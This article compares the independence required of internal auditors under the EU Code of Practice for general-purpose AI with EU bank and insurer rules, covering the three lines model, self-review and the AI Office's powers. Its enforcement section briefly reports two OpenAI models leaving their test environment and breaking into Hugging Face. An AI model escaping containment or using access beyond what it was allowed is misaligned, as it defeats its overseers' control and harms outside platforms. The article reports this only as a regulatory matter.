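# Independence of internal assurance over AI risk: the EU Code of Practice compared with bank and insurer rules

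## Risk owners, risk monitors and internal auditors

Internal assurance is the work of people inside a company who use evidence to tell its board whether the company manages its risks adequately. Their assurance is worth little unless they are in some sense independent of the people they check. Banks and insurers in the European Union have long organised this work under detailed rules. In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, whose Safety and Security chapter (from here on, the Code) includes a much shorter provision of the same kind for developers of the most advanced models. The provision concerns "systemic risk", which in the EU's AI Act means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Bankers use the same phrase for the danger that one failing institution brings down others.

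### What a board can know

A board of directors learns most of what it knows about the company's risks from the executives it oversees. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), which sets the internal audit profession's standards, describes in its position paper on risk governance how the board delegates responsibility and money to management, and management reports back on results, forecasts and risks.

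These reports can be too optimistic even when executives are not lying. Executives have staked their reputations, and often part of their pay, on the plans whose risks they describe, so reporting that a risk is under control also implies that they have done their job well. Each manager in the reporting chain below them has a similar reason to soften bad news. Economists call this an agency problem, in which one party acts for another and knows more than the other does. Directors rarely have time to investigate for themselves, and in a technical business they often lack the knowledge. The usual remedy is to give the board a source of information inside the company that does not answer to the executives.

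According to the European Banking Authority's *Consultation Paper on draft amended Guidelines on internal governance* (2025), international reforms since the financial crisis of 2007–2008 have mainly aimed to correct the "weak or superficial internal governance practices" that the crisis exposed.

### The three lines

The three lines model is the standard way to organise such a source. The first line takes risks in the course of business and owns them. The second line monitors and challenges the first. The third line, internal audit, checks both.

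Suppose the head of research at an AI company wants to release a new model in three weeks. Her team has tested whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, and the score fell just below the level at which the company's Framework (the document that sets out how it assesses and mitigates systemic risk) requires extra safeguards. She is in the first line because she is responsible for managing the risk. The chief risk officer, in the second line, reviews her decision. He asks whether the testers tried hard enough to draw out the dangerous ability and whether such a small margin is meaningful, and he may press for a delay. The internal auditor, who takes no part in the decision, examines how the company makes decisions of this type. For the last five releases, the auditor might check whether the tests came before or after the company fixed the launch date, whether the risk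 officer received all the results or only a selection, and what happened when he objected. She then tells the board how far it can trust the research head's reports and the risk officer's review.

This assignment of roles follows *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), which applies the model to AI companies. Schuett assigns the lowest level of first-line responsibility to the senior researchers who lead individual projects at a research laboratory, and to the managers of individual AI products at a large technology company. Ultimate responsibility rests with executives such as the chief technology officer or chief scientific officer.

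The lines are roles and may not match the organisation chart, since one team can have first-line and second-line duties at once. The IIA counts the second line as part of management, "never fully independent" of it whatever the reporting lines, because it supports and shapes management's decisions. The risk officer in the example helped to decide on the release, so he cannot give the board a detached view of whether the company decided well. He may also see only what the research team chooses to show him and not notice, which Schuett reports as one of the standing criticisms of the model.

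An auditor can lose her detachment too. If the head of internal audit takes over some of the risk officer's work, as happens in some companies, she can no longer give the board independent assurance about that work. In July 2026 the IIA replaced its position paper with a new statement, which reaffirmed that such arrangements need safeguards. Protecht, which sells risk-management software, says in its commentary *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026) that the new statement differs little in substance from the 2020 version. It also doubts that safeguards fully solve the problem of auditors reviewing their own work.

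The model's origins are unclear. Schuett finds the first explicit mentions in 2003, in a report by the British financial regulator and a paper by Roman Kräussl, and says the model became very popular after the financial crisis. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of respondents who knew the model said their organisation followed it. In 2021, the figure was 88% among chief audit executives in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, and 96% among those in financial institutions.

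Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model as a whole reduces risk. Some studies cover internal audit alone, including a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany, in which managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited units. But perceived risk can fall without any change in actual risk. The critics Arndorfer and Minto, whose objections Schuett summarises, blame past failures partly on second-line staff who were too close to the profit-makers and partly on staff who lacked the skill to challenge them. Changing the reporting line might reduce that closeness, but it would not improve the staff's skills.

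### Assurance and its neighbours

The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines assurance as a statement "intended to increase the level of stakeholders' confidence" in an organisation's governance, risk management and controls when compared with established criteria. An auditor who uses only a developer's own Framework as the criteria for its conduct will pass a weak Framework that everyone follows. Auditors therefore look for adequacy as well as effectiveness. Roughly, a process is adequate if it would contain the risk when people follow it, and effective if it does so in practice.

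Monitoring and advice are easy to confuse with assurance. Monitoring is the second line's continuing watch over risk, which informs management's decisions as they arise. Advice is help with improving a process. Internal auditors give both advice and assurance, and Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, notes that the new statement distinguishes the two while treating both as useful to the board. The distinction matters because an auditor who advised the research head on where to set a danger threshold is badly placed to judge that threshold a year later.

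Model evaluation, the activity most familiar in AI, tests what a model can do, for example whether it can find and exploit flaws in software. Assurance examines the company, including whether the evaluators had enough time and access, whether their findings reached the person who decided on the release, and whether anyone acted on them. A developer could run excellent evaluations and still manage risk badly. Under the Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* (read here in the Future of Life Institute's online copy), signatories run evaluations throughout a model's life as part of assessing systemic risk, so evaluations are part of the work that an assurance provider examines.

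Outside corporate governance, people often use "internal audit" for any audit that a company carries out on itself, including a test of a single model by its own engineers. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) distinguishes this loose sense from the technical one. In the technical sense, the internal audit function is a specific unit with a fixed role. It gives the board assurance about the company's risk management, controls and governance, and it sits outside senior management's chain of command. Engineers who check a colleague's model may do valuable work without meeting any part of this definition.

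External assurance comes from bodies outside the company's governance, such as an audit firm or a supervisory authority. Schuett regards them as even more independent than internal audit. However, they are less familiar with the company. An outsider who visits for a few weeks depends on what the company hands over, while an internal auditor works there all year and hears informal conversations. Under the IIA's definitions, a company can outsource all or part of its internal audit, and the contractors still provide internal assurance because they perform the function for the company's own board.

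### Independence and objectivity

The IIA defines independence as freedom from conditions that may impair the internal audit function's ability to do its work without bias. Objectivity is "an unbiased mental attitude" in the individual auditor. In *Objectivity and Independence*, a column in the IIA's magazine, Jacka complains that auditors confuse the two, perhaps because the words nearly always appear together.

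An auditor can be objective without being independent. For example, he might report honestly on the research head even though his bonus depends on her. Another auditor might be independent, reporting directly to the board on a salary that no executive can change, but admire the research head so much that he never asks her a hard question. Legislators can change an auditor's position but cannot directly control how he thinks, so rules on independence remove reasons for bias in the hope that honest judgement follows.

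An internal auditor should not check her own work. She needs direct access to the board, without going through the executives, and some protection if her findings annoy people who could dismiss her or cut her pay. She also needs staff, data and enough technical knowledge to avoid relying on the researchers' word for everything, which would make her dependent on them whatever the terms of her contract. She still needs contact with the business. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026), a briefing for directors, warns that independence "does not mean complete isolation", and an auditor who never speaks to the researchers will not learn what to ask.

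### The two functions of the management body

"The board" is a loose term because European companies organise their top level in different ways. EU financial law instead uses the term "management body" and gives that body two functions: running the company (the executive function) and overseeing the people who run it (the supervisory function).

A two-tier system, as in Germany, splits these functions between a management board of executives and a supervisory board on which no executive may sit. In a one-tier system, a single board of executive and non-executive directors performs both. *Response to consultation on revised Guidelines on internal governance under CRD*, a submission to the EBA, stresses that in several member states the directors of one-tier boards exercise both functions collectively, and objects to rules that would assign responsibilities to individuals. The banking industry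 defends these national differences. EBF (2025), the European Banking Federation's response, objected when the EBA's 2025 draft dropped a passage telling supervisors to specify, where necessary, which body performs which function under national law.

In a two-tier company, an auditor's report that goes only to the management board reaches only the people it is about. In a one-tier company, the report reaches the non-executives, but the executives sit on the same board, and the IIA observes that in some jurisdictions the chief executive may even chair it. Access to "the management body" is therefore most useful to an auditor when it means access to the supervisory function without executives present.

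### Three rulebooks and their legal force

The Code is voluntary. In a statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, its chairs and vice-chairs call it a tool for complying with the AI Act. The Act binds every provider of a model with systemic risk, whether or not the provider signs the Code. Signatories can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, while other providers must show the Commission that they comply by other adequate means. A signatory that neglects one of the Code's measures weakens its evidence of compliance but does not automatically break the Act. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these obligations. The responsibilities that signatories assign under Measure 8.1 include internal assurance.

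The Capital Requirements Directive (CRD) binds member states and applies to banks through the national laws that implement it. It requires the EBA to issue guidelines on internal governance, which contain most of the detail on internal control functions (the banking term for risk management, compliance and internal audit). The EBA Guidelines are not strictly law, but the EBA, following its founding regulation, states that supervisors and banks "must make every effort to comply". A supervisor that does not intend to comply must tell the EBA why. This arrangement is called "comply or explain", although the duty to explain falls on the supervisor first. Once a supervisor has adopted the Guidelines, a bank that ignores them can expect criticism in its next supervisory review. References here are to the 2021 version; the EBA consulted on a revision in August 2025.

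Insurers are subject to the most binding rules. Solvency II consists of a 2009 directive, which works through national law as the CRD does, and the Commission's Delegated Regulation 2015/35, which applies directly to insurers in every member state. The regulation includes several independence rules that appear in guidelines for banks. Together, the directive and the regulation require four key functions: risk management, compliance, internal audit and an actuarial function that checks the calculation of what the insurer owes its policyholders. The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) adds its own guidelines, also on a comply-or-explain basis.

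The comparison is limited because the two sets of rules protect different people. The financial rules exist mainly to keep firms solvent and to protect depositors and policyholders. Bank failures also hurt taxpayers and the wider economy, but a loss that threatens a bank also threatens its shareholders and directors, so its board has selfish reasons to want bad news early. The Code concerns harm to people who may have no dealings with the developer, such as the victims of an attack that a model made easier. Lawsuits and lost reputation make the company suffer some of the consequences, but Schuett notes that private and public interests align only occasionally. A developer's board may therefore be less eager than a bank's to hear what its auditor has found, even where the two auditors hold the same formal position.

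## What the EU Code asks of internal assurance

The Code covers internal assurance in Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a signatory is responsible for systemic risk. Measure 8.1 covers the responsibilities, Measure 8.2 the staff, money, information and computing power for carrying them out, and Measure 8.3 the company's risk culture. Only a few sentences of Measure 8.1 deal with assurance, and they are hard to apply mostly because of words such as "suitable", "equivalent" and "appropriate".

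### Four responsibilities

Measure 8.1 divides the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. Oversight means supervising the company's processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. Ownership means managing the risks, including the response to serious incidents. Support and monitoring means helping the risk owners and tracking what they do. Assurance means telling the supervisory function of the management body, or another independent body, whether the processes are adequate. Ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance correspond to the first, second and third lines of defence, with the board's oversight above them.

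Signatories allocate these responsibilities across five levels: the supervisory function, the executive function, operational teams, internal assurance providers and external assurance providers. They may do so in whatever way suits their governance structure and complexity. The Code lists both kinds of assurance provider with the qualifier "if available". Under the definition of assurance a few lines earlier, however, a signatory always provides internal assurance, and only external assurance depends on what is appropriate. A signatory must therefore give its board internal assurance even if it employs nobody whose job is to provide it. The task would then presumably fall to an executive or an operational team, although the board wants assurance so that it does not have to rely on them alone.

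Measure 8.1 also contains a safe harbour. A signatory is presumed to have fulfilled the Measure if it meets four conditions, one for each responsibility. The conditions apply "as appropriate for the systemic risks" of its models, and three of them have a lighter version for smaller firms.

| Responsibility | Who holds it under the presumption | Lighter version for smaller firms |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific committee of the supervisory function, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | Mainly one member of the supervisory function |
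| Ownership | Executives who also run the business that creates the risk, such as the head of research, and operational managers below them | None |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not also run research, product development or other risky core business | At least one executive with this task |
| Assurance | A "relevant party", such as a head of internal audit or a sub-committee, with support from an internal audit function "or equivalent" and, as appropriate, from external assurance | The supervisory function itself, which periodically assesses the processes |

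The smaller firms are small and medium-sized enterprises, which in EU usage have fewer than 250 employees, and small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750. Both categories also have financial ceilings. The lighter version changes assurance most. In a large signatory somebody reports to the supervisory function, while in a small one the supervisory function makes its own assessment, for example by approving a document called the Framework assessment. If its members only approve what the executives have written, they have no second source of information. The condition on monitoring is also looser, because the sentence for smaller firms does not repeat the ban on combining the monitoring role with core business. A co-founder who runs research could therefore plausibly monitor it as well.

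A signatory that organises itself differently can still argue that its arrangements satisfy the general wording of Measure 8.1. A signatory that meets all four conditions is presumed to comply with that Measure, but not with the AI Act. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) explains that the Act reserves its own presumption of conformity for harmonised European standards. It adds that the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, has deleted the Commission's power to give a code general validity. The Commission could have used that power to extend the Code to companies that had not signed it.

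### Where independence appears

In Measure 8.1, the word "independent" describes the body that receives the assurer's reports. The assurer reports either to the supervisory function or to "another suitable independent body (such as a council or board)". The word "another" implies that the supervisory function is itself independent. But the Measure contains no test of whether its members are, so a supervisory board made up of the chief executive's friends and early investors would fit the wording.

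The executive who monitors risk "must not also be responsible" for core business activities that may produce systemic risk. This rule does not use the word "independent".

The Code sets no comparable rule for the person who provides assurance. The presumption requires only that a "relevant party" has the responsibility, that an internal audit function or its equivalent supports that party, and that the signatory's "internal assurance activities are appropriate". In the three lines model, the auditor is more independent of the business than the risk officer is, but the Code's express rules are stricter for the risk officer. Suppose that the head of research from the earlier example has a deputy. If the company made him its monitoring executive while he kept his research duties, it would lose the presumption, but the Code does not expressly stop it from putting him in charge of assurance on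 the same terms.

The Code's "relevant sub-committee" could be the supervisory board's own audit committee, which would then be part of the body it is supposed to inform. The committee could do useful work with the support of an internal audit function, but without one it would depend on the executives for its evidence. The Code's next sentence begins "This individual", which suggests that the drafters mainly had a person in mind.

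Measure 8.3 comes closest to a general statement about the independence of staff. It commits signatories to promote a healthy risk culture and take appropriate measures so that everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1, including assurers, takes "a reasoned and balanced approach to systemic risk". One of the Code's seven example indicators of a healthy culture combines suitable incentives with "sufficient independence" for staff who assess and mitigate systemic risk. A signatory whose staff lack that independence can point to other indicators, such as anonymous surveys in which employees report that they are comfortable raising concerns. The example also probably does not cover internal auditors, because it mentions only staff who assess and mitigate systemic risk, and an auditor who keeps a proper distance does neither.

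Another of the seven examples is that the company does not retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion and bad performance reviews. The wording fits whistleblowers better than auditors doing their ordinary work, because an auditor who loses her bonus over a harsh report to her own board has not given the authorities any information.

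The Code's glossary defines "independent external", which the chapter applies to evaluators who test models from outside the company, but it does not define internal independence. The AI Office has also held a workshop on how to judge outside evaluators, and the results appear in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. An employee cannot be external, so neither the definition nor the workshop settles how independent an internal auditor must be from the people she audits.

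### From sixteen commitments to ten

Independent experts appointed by the Commission wrote the Code in several rounds over about nine months. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of December 2024, they warned readers not to infer much from unchanged passages, because "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet". This is a reason to be cautious about treating a gap in the text as deliberate.

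The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) followed in March. It contained sixteen commitments on safety and security, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, while the final chapter has ten. Much of the reduction came from merging commitments, and two of the mergers affect assurance. The third draft had a separate commitment on assessing whether the Framework was adequate, which the final text covers within Measure 1.3. It had another on protection from retaliation, which became one of the example indicators in Measure 8.3.

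The change to the retaliation provision weakened the position of staff on paper, because a separate commitment became one possible sign of a good culture. Existing law may partly explain the change. According to the Code's recitals, Measure 8.3 does not affect obligations under the EU's whistleblower directive, which protects people who report breaches of EU law. But in the statement that the Future of Life Institute reproduces, the chairs and vice-chairs described current whistleblower protections as limited and asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated reporting channel. They gave no reason for the wording on assurance, referring only in general terms to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints".

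### Two readings of "internal audit function, or equivalent"

The Code uses the internal audit profession's terms "Chief Audit Executive", "Head of Internal Audit" and "internal audit function". If these terms keep their professional meaning, a signatory that relies on the presumption also takes on the profession's independence rules, but if they are only examples of job titles and departments, the signatory decides how independent its assurer should be.

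These rules are in the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* of 2024, which "apply to all internal audit functions" and separate mandatory requirements from advice on carrying them out. Principle 7 concerns the function's position in the organisation. Under Standard 7.1, the head of internal audit confirms to the board at least once a year that the function is independent, and reports any incident that may have impaired its independence. Because she cannot make herself independent, the IIA also expects the board to have a direct reporting relationship with her, authorise her appointment and removal, contribute to decisions on her performance and pay, and meet her without senior management present.

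Under Principle 2, the Standards presume that an auditor's objectivity is impaired if she gives assurance on an activity she was responsible for in the previous twelve months. A deputy head of research who moved to internal audit in March could not review the research department's release decisions that summer.

These ideas predate the 2024 text. *Standards Update Mapping new to old* links Principles 2 and 7 to the previous edition, under which the chief audit executive had "direct and unrestricted access" to senior management and the board. That edition suggested a dual reporting relationship as one way to secure this access. In such a relationship, the chief audit executive usually answers to the board on the substance of the work and to another executive on administrative matters such as expenses.

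There is a good case for importing these rules. Lawyers normally give a technical term its technical meaning, and the Code places this one beside two job titles from the same profession. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), a paper written to inform guidance on Commitment 8, calls internal audit "standard governance infrastructure" in listed companies, financial services and public institutions. It describes unrestricted access to internal information as part of the function's intended design. The Code's recitals also support this reading, since Signatories recognise in them that appropriate measures will often require at least the state of the art, and that they should interpret every measure in light of the aim to assess and mitigate systemic risk.

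However, the Institute of Internal Auditors' (IIA's) own definition of an internal audit function weakens this argument. *How to Implement Global Internal Audit Standards* (IIA, 2025) quotes the definition, which describes a "professional individual or group" responsible for assurance and advisory services. The definition does not include independence, which is a separate requirement that a function may meet or fail. A signatory could therefore have an internal audit function in the IIA's sense that breaches the IIA's rules, and on a strict reading the Code requires only the function.

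The words "or equivalent" weaken the link further, because the Code does not specify in what respect the substitute must be equivalent. A safety team that reviews other teams' work could be equivalent in its tasks but not in its position. The recitals also permit rather than require use of the Standards: signatories "may be able to rely on international standards". The drafters could have required independence or separation here, as they did for the board's substitute, the monitoring executive and the external evaluators.

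Reading the Code as leaving everything up to the signatory also creates a problem, because the head of research could then assure the board that her own processes are adequate. The board would learn nothing from this assurance that it had not already heard from the risk's owner, and the Code would have no reason to list assurance as a separate responsibility.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), dated 28 October, addresses how to interpret Commitment 8 and what providers should do first. It concentrates on Measure 8.1 because "the need for clarification is greatest here". Its legal analysis considers the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of each provision. It also applies the general EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (a provision should have a practical effect).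 The report then compares the measures with best practice in other safety-critical industries and offers a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1.

Those methods lead to different conclusions about how independent the assurer must be. The ordinary meaning of "appropriate" and "or equivalent" favours the signatory's discretion. The surrounding text gives some support to each side, since the Code separates assurance from ownership and monitoring but states its rules of separation elsewhere. Purpose and *effet utile* support a minimum that no signatory can waive: assurers should not judge their own work, and should be able to report their conclusions to the supervisory function without an executive rewriting them. Proportionality would raise that minimum for a company whose models carry greater risks.

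The IIA's more specific protections are much harder to derive from the Code. A signatory would fall short of the Standards if its chief executive alone could dismiss the head of internal audit, or if its board never met her in private, but it could still credibly argue that its assurance is "appropriate".

The Commission's report could influence how the AI Office settles such arguments. Its checklist is an obvious source of questions for officials who want to know how a company has allocated its responsibilities. Under the Code's recitals, signatories interpret the chapter in accordance with any AI Office guidance on the Act, but the report does not by itself change the Code or bind signatories.

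### What there is to assure

Under Measure 8.1, assurance covers the adequacy of a signatory's "systemic risk assessment and mitigation processes and measures". This includes most of the chapter. An assurer could examine how a signatory identifies risks, evaluates its models, estimates the likelihood and severity of harm, sets criteria for acceptable risk, adds a safety margin, protects its models from theft and monitors them after release.

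Test results do not reveal some of the most important material, which is the developer's own judgements. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that developers decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions. The paper proposes a public taxonomy of such choices. An internal auditor with proper access could already find many of them in meeting notes and abandoned drafts that stay inside the company.

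Internal assurance would most naturally cover the Framework assessment under Measure 1.3. A signatory carries out this assessment every twelve months from the date it places a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its Framework, or its adherence to it, has weakened materially. The Code's examples of such grounds include a material change in how the company develops models, safeguards that have become less effective, and a serious incident or near miss, including an incident with another company's similar model.

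The assessment covers adequacy and adherence. The adequacy part examines whether the Framework suits the risks of the signatory's models, given how the signatory develops and uses them now and expects to over the next twelve months. The adherence part records each departure from the Framework since the last assessment, the reasons for it, and any measures needed to prevent more. If there is a risk of future departures, the signatory draws up a remediation plan.

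Measure 1.3 does not specify who does this work. Suppose that, in one of the five releases from the earlier example, the research team ran its biological-weapons tests after the company had announced the launch, although the Framework required them before the announcement. The adherence part should record this breach. If the head of research writes the assessment, she decides whether to report her own team's breach and how to explain it. The chief risk officer is better placed to write it, but he took part in the release decision and may have allowed the breach.

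Measure 8.1 does not clearly close this gap, because it ties assurance to adequacy and does not mention adherence. One could argue that a process people routinely ignore is not adequate. A lawyer for a signatory might answer that the drafters used both words in Measure 1.3 but only "adequacy" in Measure 8.1. On that reading, the assurer must tell the board whether the Framework is well designed, but nobody independent has to check whether the company follows it.

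No provision of the Code requires the assurer to take part in the Framework assessment. The lighter rule for smaller firms gives the supervisory function's approval of the assessment as an example of how to meet the assurance condition, which shows that the drafters connected assurance with the assessment. But an assurer who writes the assessment becomes part of the process on which she is supposed to give the board an opinion. A sounder arrangement, which the Code permits but does not require, is for the risk officer's team to prepare the assessment and for the internal auditor to review it, sample the evidence and report separately to the supervisory function.

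The AI Office does not automatically receive the assessment either. Measure 1.4 gives it unredacted access to the Framework and each update within five business days of confirmation. Each update comes with a changelog explaining how and why the Framework changed. An assessment that leads to no update may therefore stay inside the company unless the AI Office asks for it.

### Signatories and other providers

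By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, which contains Commitment 8. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign. Many smaller companies that have no model with systemic risk have also signed, but Commitment 8 has no practical effect on them.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires signatories and non-signatories of the Code alike to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. It does not mention internal audit or assurance to the board, so a non-signatory such as Meta would not break the Act merely by having neither. The Code may still affect non-signatories indirectly because, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report by the AI governance research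 organisation GovAI, it informs the Commission's assessment of their alternative approaches. A non-signatory with no internal check on its risk management should expect the Commission to ask what it has instead.

Under Measure 1.1, signatories also describe in their Framework how they allocate responsibility for systemic risk. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives this subject its own section in its template for a hypothetical developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). If a signatory leaves its assurer's reporting line out of the description, the AI Office could easily begin by asking about it.

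### The AI Office's powers since August 2026

The obligations on providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. Under the Act, it can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), and request corrective measures (Article 93). Gao (2026) adds in *EU AI regulation enters the phase of "substantive enforcement"*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that the AI Office can have a model taken off the market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101).

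These powers are better suited to examining models than governance. An evaluation under Article 92 can show that a model helps with a cyberattack, but not whether the head of internal audit feared for her job. The AI Office depends mainly on documents and written answers to find that out. It could ask for the internal auditor's reports, her contract, the minutes of the committee that received her findings and the latest Framework assessment. A fine would also require a breach of the Act, and poor protection for an auditor is not a breach in itself, so her weak position would count mainly as evidence. If the only people who judged a company's risk management adequate were those who run it, the AI Office would have reason to give their judgement little weight.

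Staffing limits how often officials can look this closely. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100. Martino Lena reports that Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading AI companies, which would give officials some of the daily contact that internal auditors have. Until something similar exists, a small office has to trust much of what companies report about themselves.

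On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). Attention then turned mainly to safety incidents. In July OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treated incidents at AI companies as the first test of the new powers. By late November the Commission had put questions to both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

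Incidents, rather than the companies' audit arrangements, prompted these inquiries. The Commission's work with signatories has also tended to focus on other subjects. Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes a meeting of the Signatory Taskforce, a forum for companies that have signed the Code, on risk forecasting and harmful manipulation. But an incident inquiry can quickly lead to questions about Commitment 8. A serious incident may be grounds for a new Framework assessment under Measure 1.3, and the AI Office can ask to see that assessment. The Office can then ask who wrote it, whether anyone outside the research organisation checked it, and what the supervisory function was told.

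Staff can also report suspected violations to the AI Office themselves. Gao writes that the Commission has opened a secure and confidential reporting tool for people who work with AI providers. An internal auditor whose board has ignored her could use it, but doing so would put her career at considerable risk.

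## Separation from the work being checked

Nobody should assess work that they did, designed or stand to profit from. Without this separation, the other parts of independence are of little use, since an auditor with a secure job and direct access to the board is still a poor judge of a release she approved. Inside the company, the Code expressly applies this principle only to the executive who monitors risk, who may not also run risky core business. The rules for banks and insurers apply it much more widely and make exceptions mainly for small firms.

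### The self-review threat

Auditors call the danger of judging one's own work the self-review threat. People who review their own work may hide a mistake to protect their reputation, but they may also fail to see it. Suppose the testers in the earlier example assumed that an attacker would put questions to the model one at a time, in plain English. If they review their own test, they will probably make the same assumption again and find the test thorough, even if they are honest. A colleague who never shared the assumption might ask what happens when an attacker spreads a question over twenty conversations.

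The prospect of profit also distorts judgement. A sales manager who never worked on the model has no blind spot about its tests, but if her bonus depends on the launch date, she has a reason to approve them. Choosing a reviewer who did not do the work does not remove that reason, so the financial rulebooks also regulate pay.

The second line cannot avoid the self-review threat entirely, because its job includes taking part in risk decisions. The current EBA Guidelines expect a bank's risk management function to be "actively involved in all material risk management decisions" (reprinted with proposed changes marked in the EBA's *Consultation Paper on Draft revised Guidelines on internal governance under Directive 2013/36/EU*, 2025). The function helps shape the risk strategy early and proposes ways to reduce risks, while the business units remain accountable for their decisions. A chief risk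 officer who recommends a safety margin may therefore have to judge later whether it is wide enough. The Guidelines allow this much self-review. Advice is most useful before a decision, and internal audit can examine both the margin and the advice afterwards.

No other control function inside the company checks the internal auditor in the same way. If she chose the safety margin herself, a mistake in it could easily go unnoticed until an outsider found it or an accident revealed it. She therefore has to stay out of both the risk officer's work and the researchers'.

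### Which banking text applies

The EBA consulted on amendments to its *Guidelines on internal governance under CRD* from 7 August to 7 November 2025. The amendments were still a draft in August 2026, when the EBA's page for the guidelines listed the 2021 version as in force.

A 2024 amendment known as CRD VI strengthened the internal governance rules in the directive behind the Guidelines. Member states had until 10 January 2026 to write the new rules into national law, but some were late. The law firm Gide reports in *CRD VI, final act* that France adopted them through an ordinance and a decree in April 2026 and a ministerial order in July. Banks in countries that have adopted the new rules follow them alongside guidelines written for the old version of the directive.

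### The EBA's conditions for independence

The 2021 Guidelines treat an internal control function as independent if it meets four conditions:

- Its staff perform no operational tasks within the activities that they monitor and control.
- It is organisationally separate from those activities.
- Its head is not subordinate to anyone who manages those activities.
- The pay of its staff does not depend on how well those activities perform, and is not otherwise likely to compromise their objectivity.

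The draft keeps all four requirements, and a company must meet every one, so a generous pay policy cannot make up for a bad reporting line. A safety evaluation team with its own budget and its own office floor would still fail if its head reported to the head of research.

The ban on operational tasks covers only the activities that the function checks. In principle, a compliance officer who monitors lending could help choose the bank's office furniture. Internal auditors can take on far fewer operational tasks, because their remit covers the whole company and so almost any such task.

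Separation still allows the people who check the work to talk to those who do it. Under the Guidelines, banks should give conflicting activities to different people and set up information barriers, for example by physically separating certain departments. But the risk management function "should not be prevented from interacting" with the business units whose risks it controls. In an AI company, the risk officer's staff could attend the research team's planning meetings and read its test logs without losing their independence, but they would lose it if they ran the tests for a release they were supposed to challenge.

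### Combining functions in a bank

A small bank may not be able to afford a separate head for each control function. The 2021 Guidelines allow it to combine risk management with compliance where this is proportionate to its size and complexity, but internal audit "should not" be combined with another control function. The draft changes "should not" to "must not".

The difference arises because risk management and compliance both monitor the business, while internal audit reviews both of them. A bank that merges risk management and compliance loses a second opinion, but the merged team still examines other people's work, because neither function exists mainly to check the other. If the bank merged internal audit with either function, auditors would be reviewing their own department.

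The CRD also requires the head of risk management to be "an independent senior manager with distinct responsibility for the risk management function", as restated in a published EBA Q&A. "Distinct responsibility" means that managing risk is a separate job rather than a duty attached to another post. If the bank's activities are too small or simple to justify a dedicated person, another senior person may do the job as long as there is no conflict of interest. The Guidelines give the head of legal as an example. In a significant bank, a head of risk who does not sit on the management body should have no responsibilities for other functions.

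CRD VI extends the requirement to be an independent senior manager to the heads of compliance and internal audit. It also defines the heads of control functions as the people at the highest level who effectively manage the functions from day to day, so a bank could not comply by giving one person the title while another did the work.

The EBA's draft would make banks justify combining roles more carefully. A bank that puts risk management or compliance under a senior person with another job would have to show that its activities do not call for a dedicated head. It would also have to assess the conflicts of interest, deal with any it finds and document the decision. The person would need enough time for both jobs.

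The draft also allows an executive member of the management body to head a control function, subject to safeguards that include suitable performance indicators, objective appraisal and pay, and "an independent mindset". A supervisor can check the indicators and the pay, but not whether the executive has an independent mindset.

Another change makes doubtful combinations of duties easier to find. Under CRD VI, banks draw up a statement of duties for each executive, senior manager and key function holder, and a map showing how these duties fit together. A supervisor can see from the map whether the person monitoring a risk also runs the business that creates it. The German Banking Industry Committee's *Comments EBA Consultation Paper on Draft revised Guidelines on internal governance* (2025) criticised the level of detail required by the draft guidelines and argued that existing organisation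 charts and similar documents should be enough.

The committee, which represents five banking associations, also objected that the draft deletes the word "independent" from a description of the control functions that the management body must put in place and from a passage on the compliance function. It called the deletions unnecessary, given how much the draft stresses independence elsewhere. If the EBA does not restore the word, the committee wants at least an opening statement that the principle of independence applies even where the text does not mention it.

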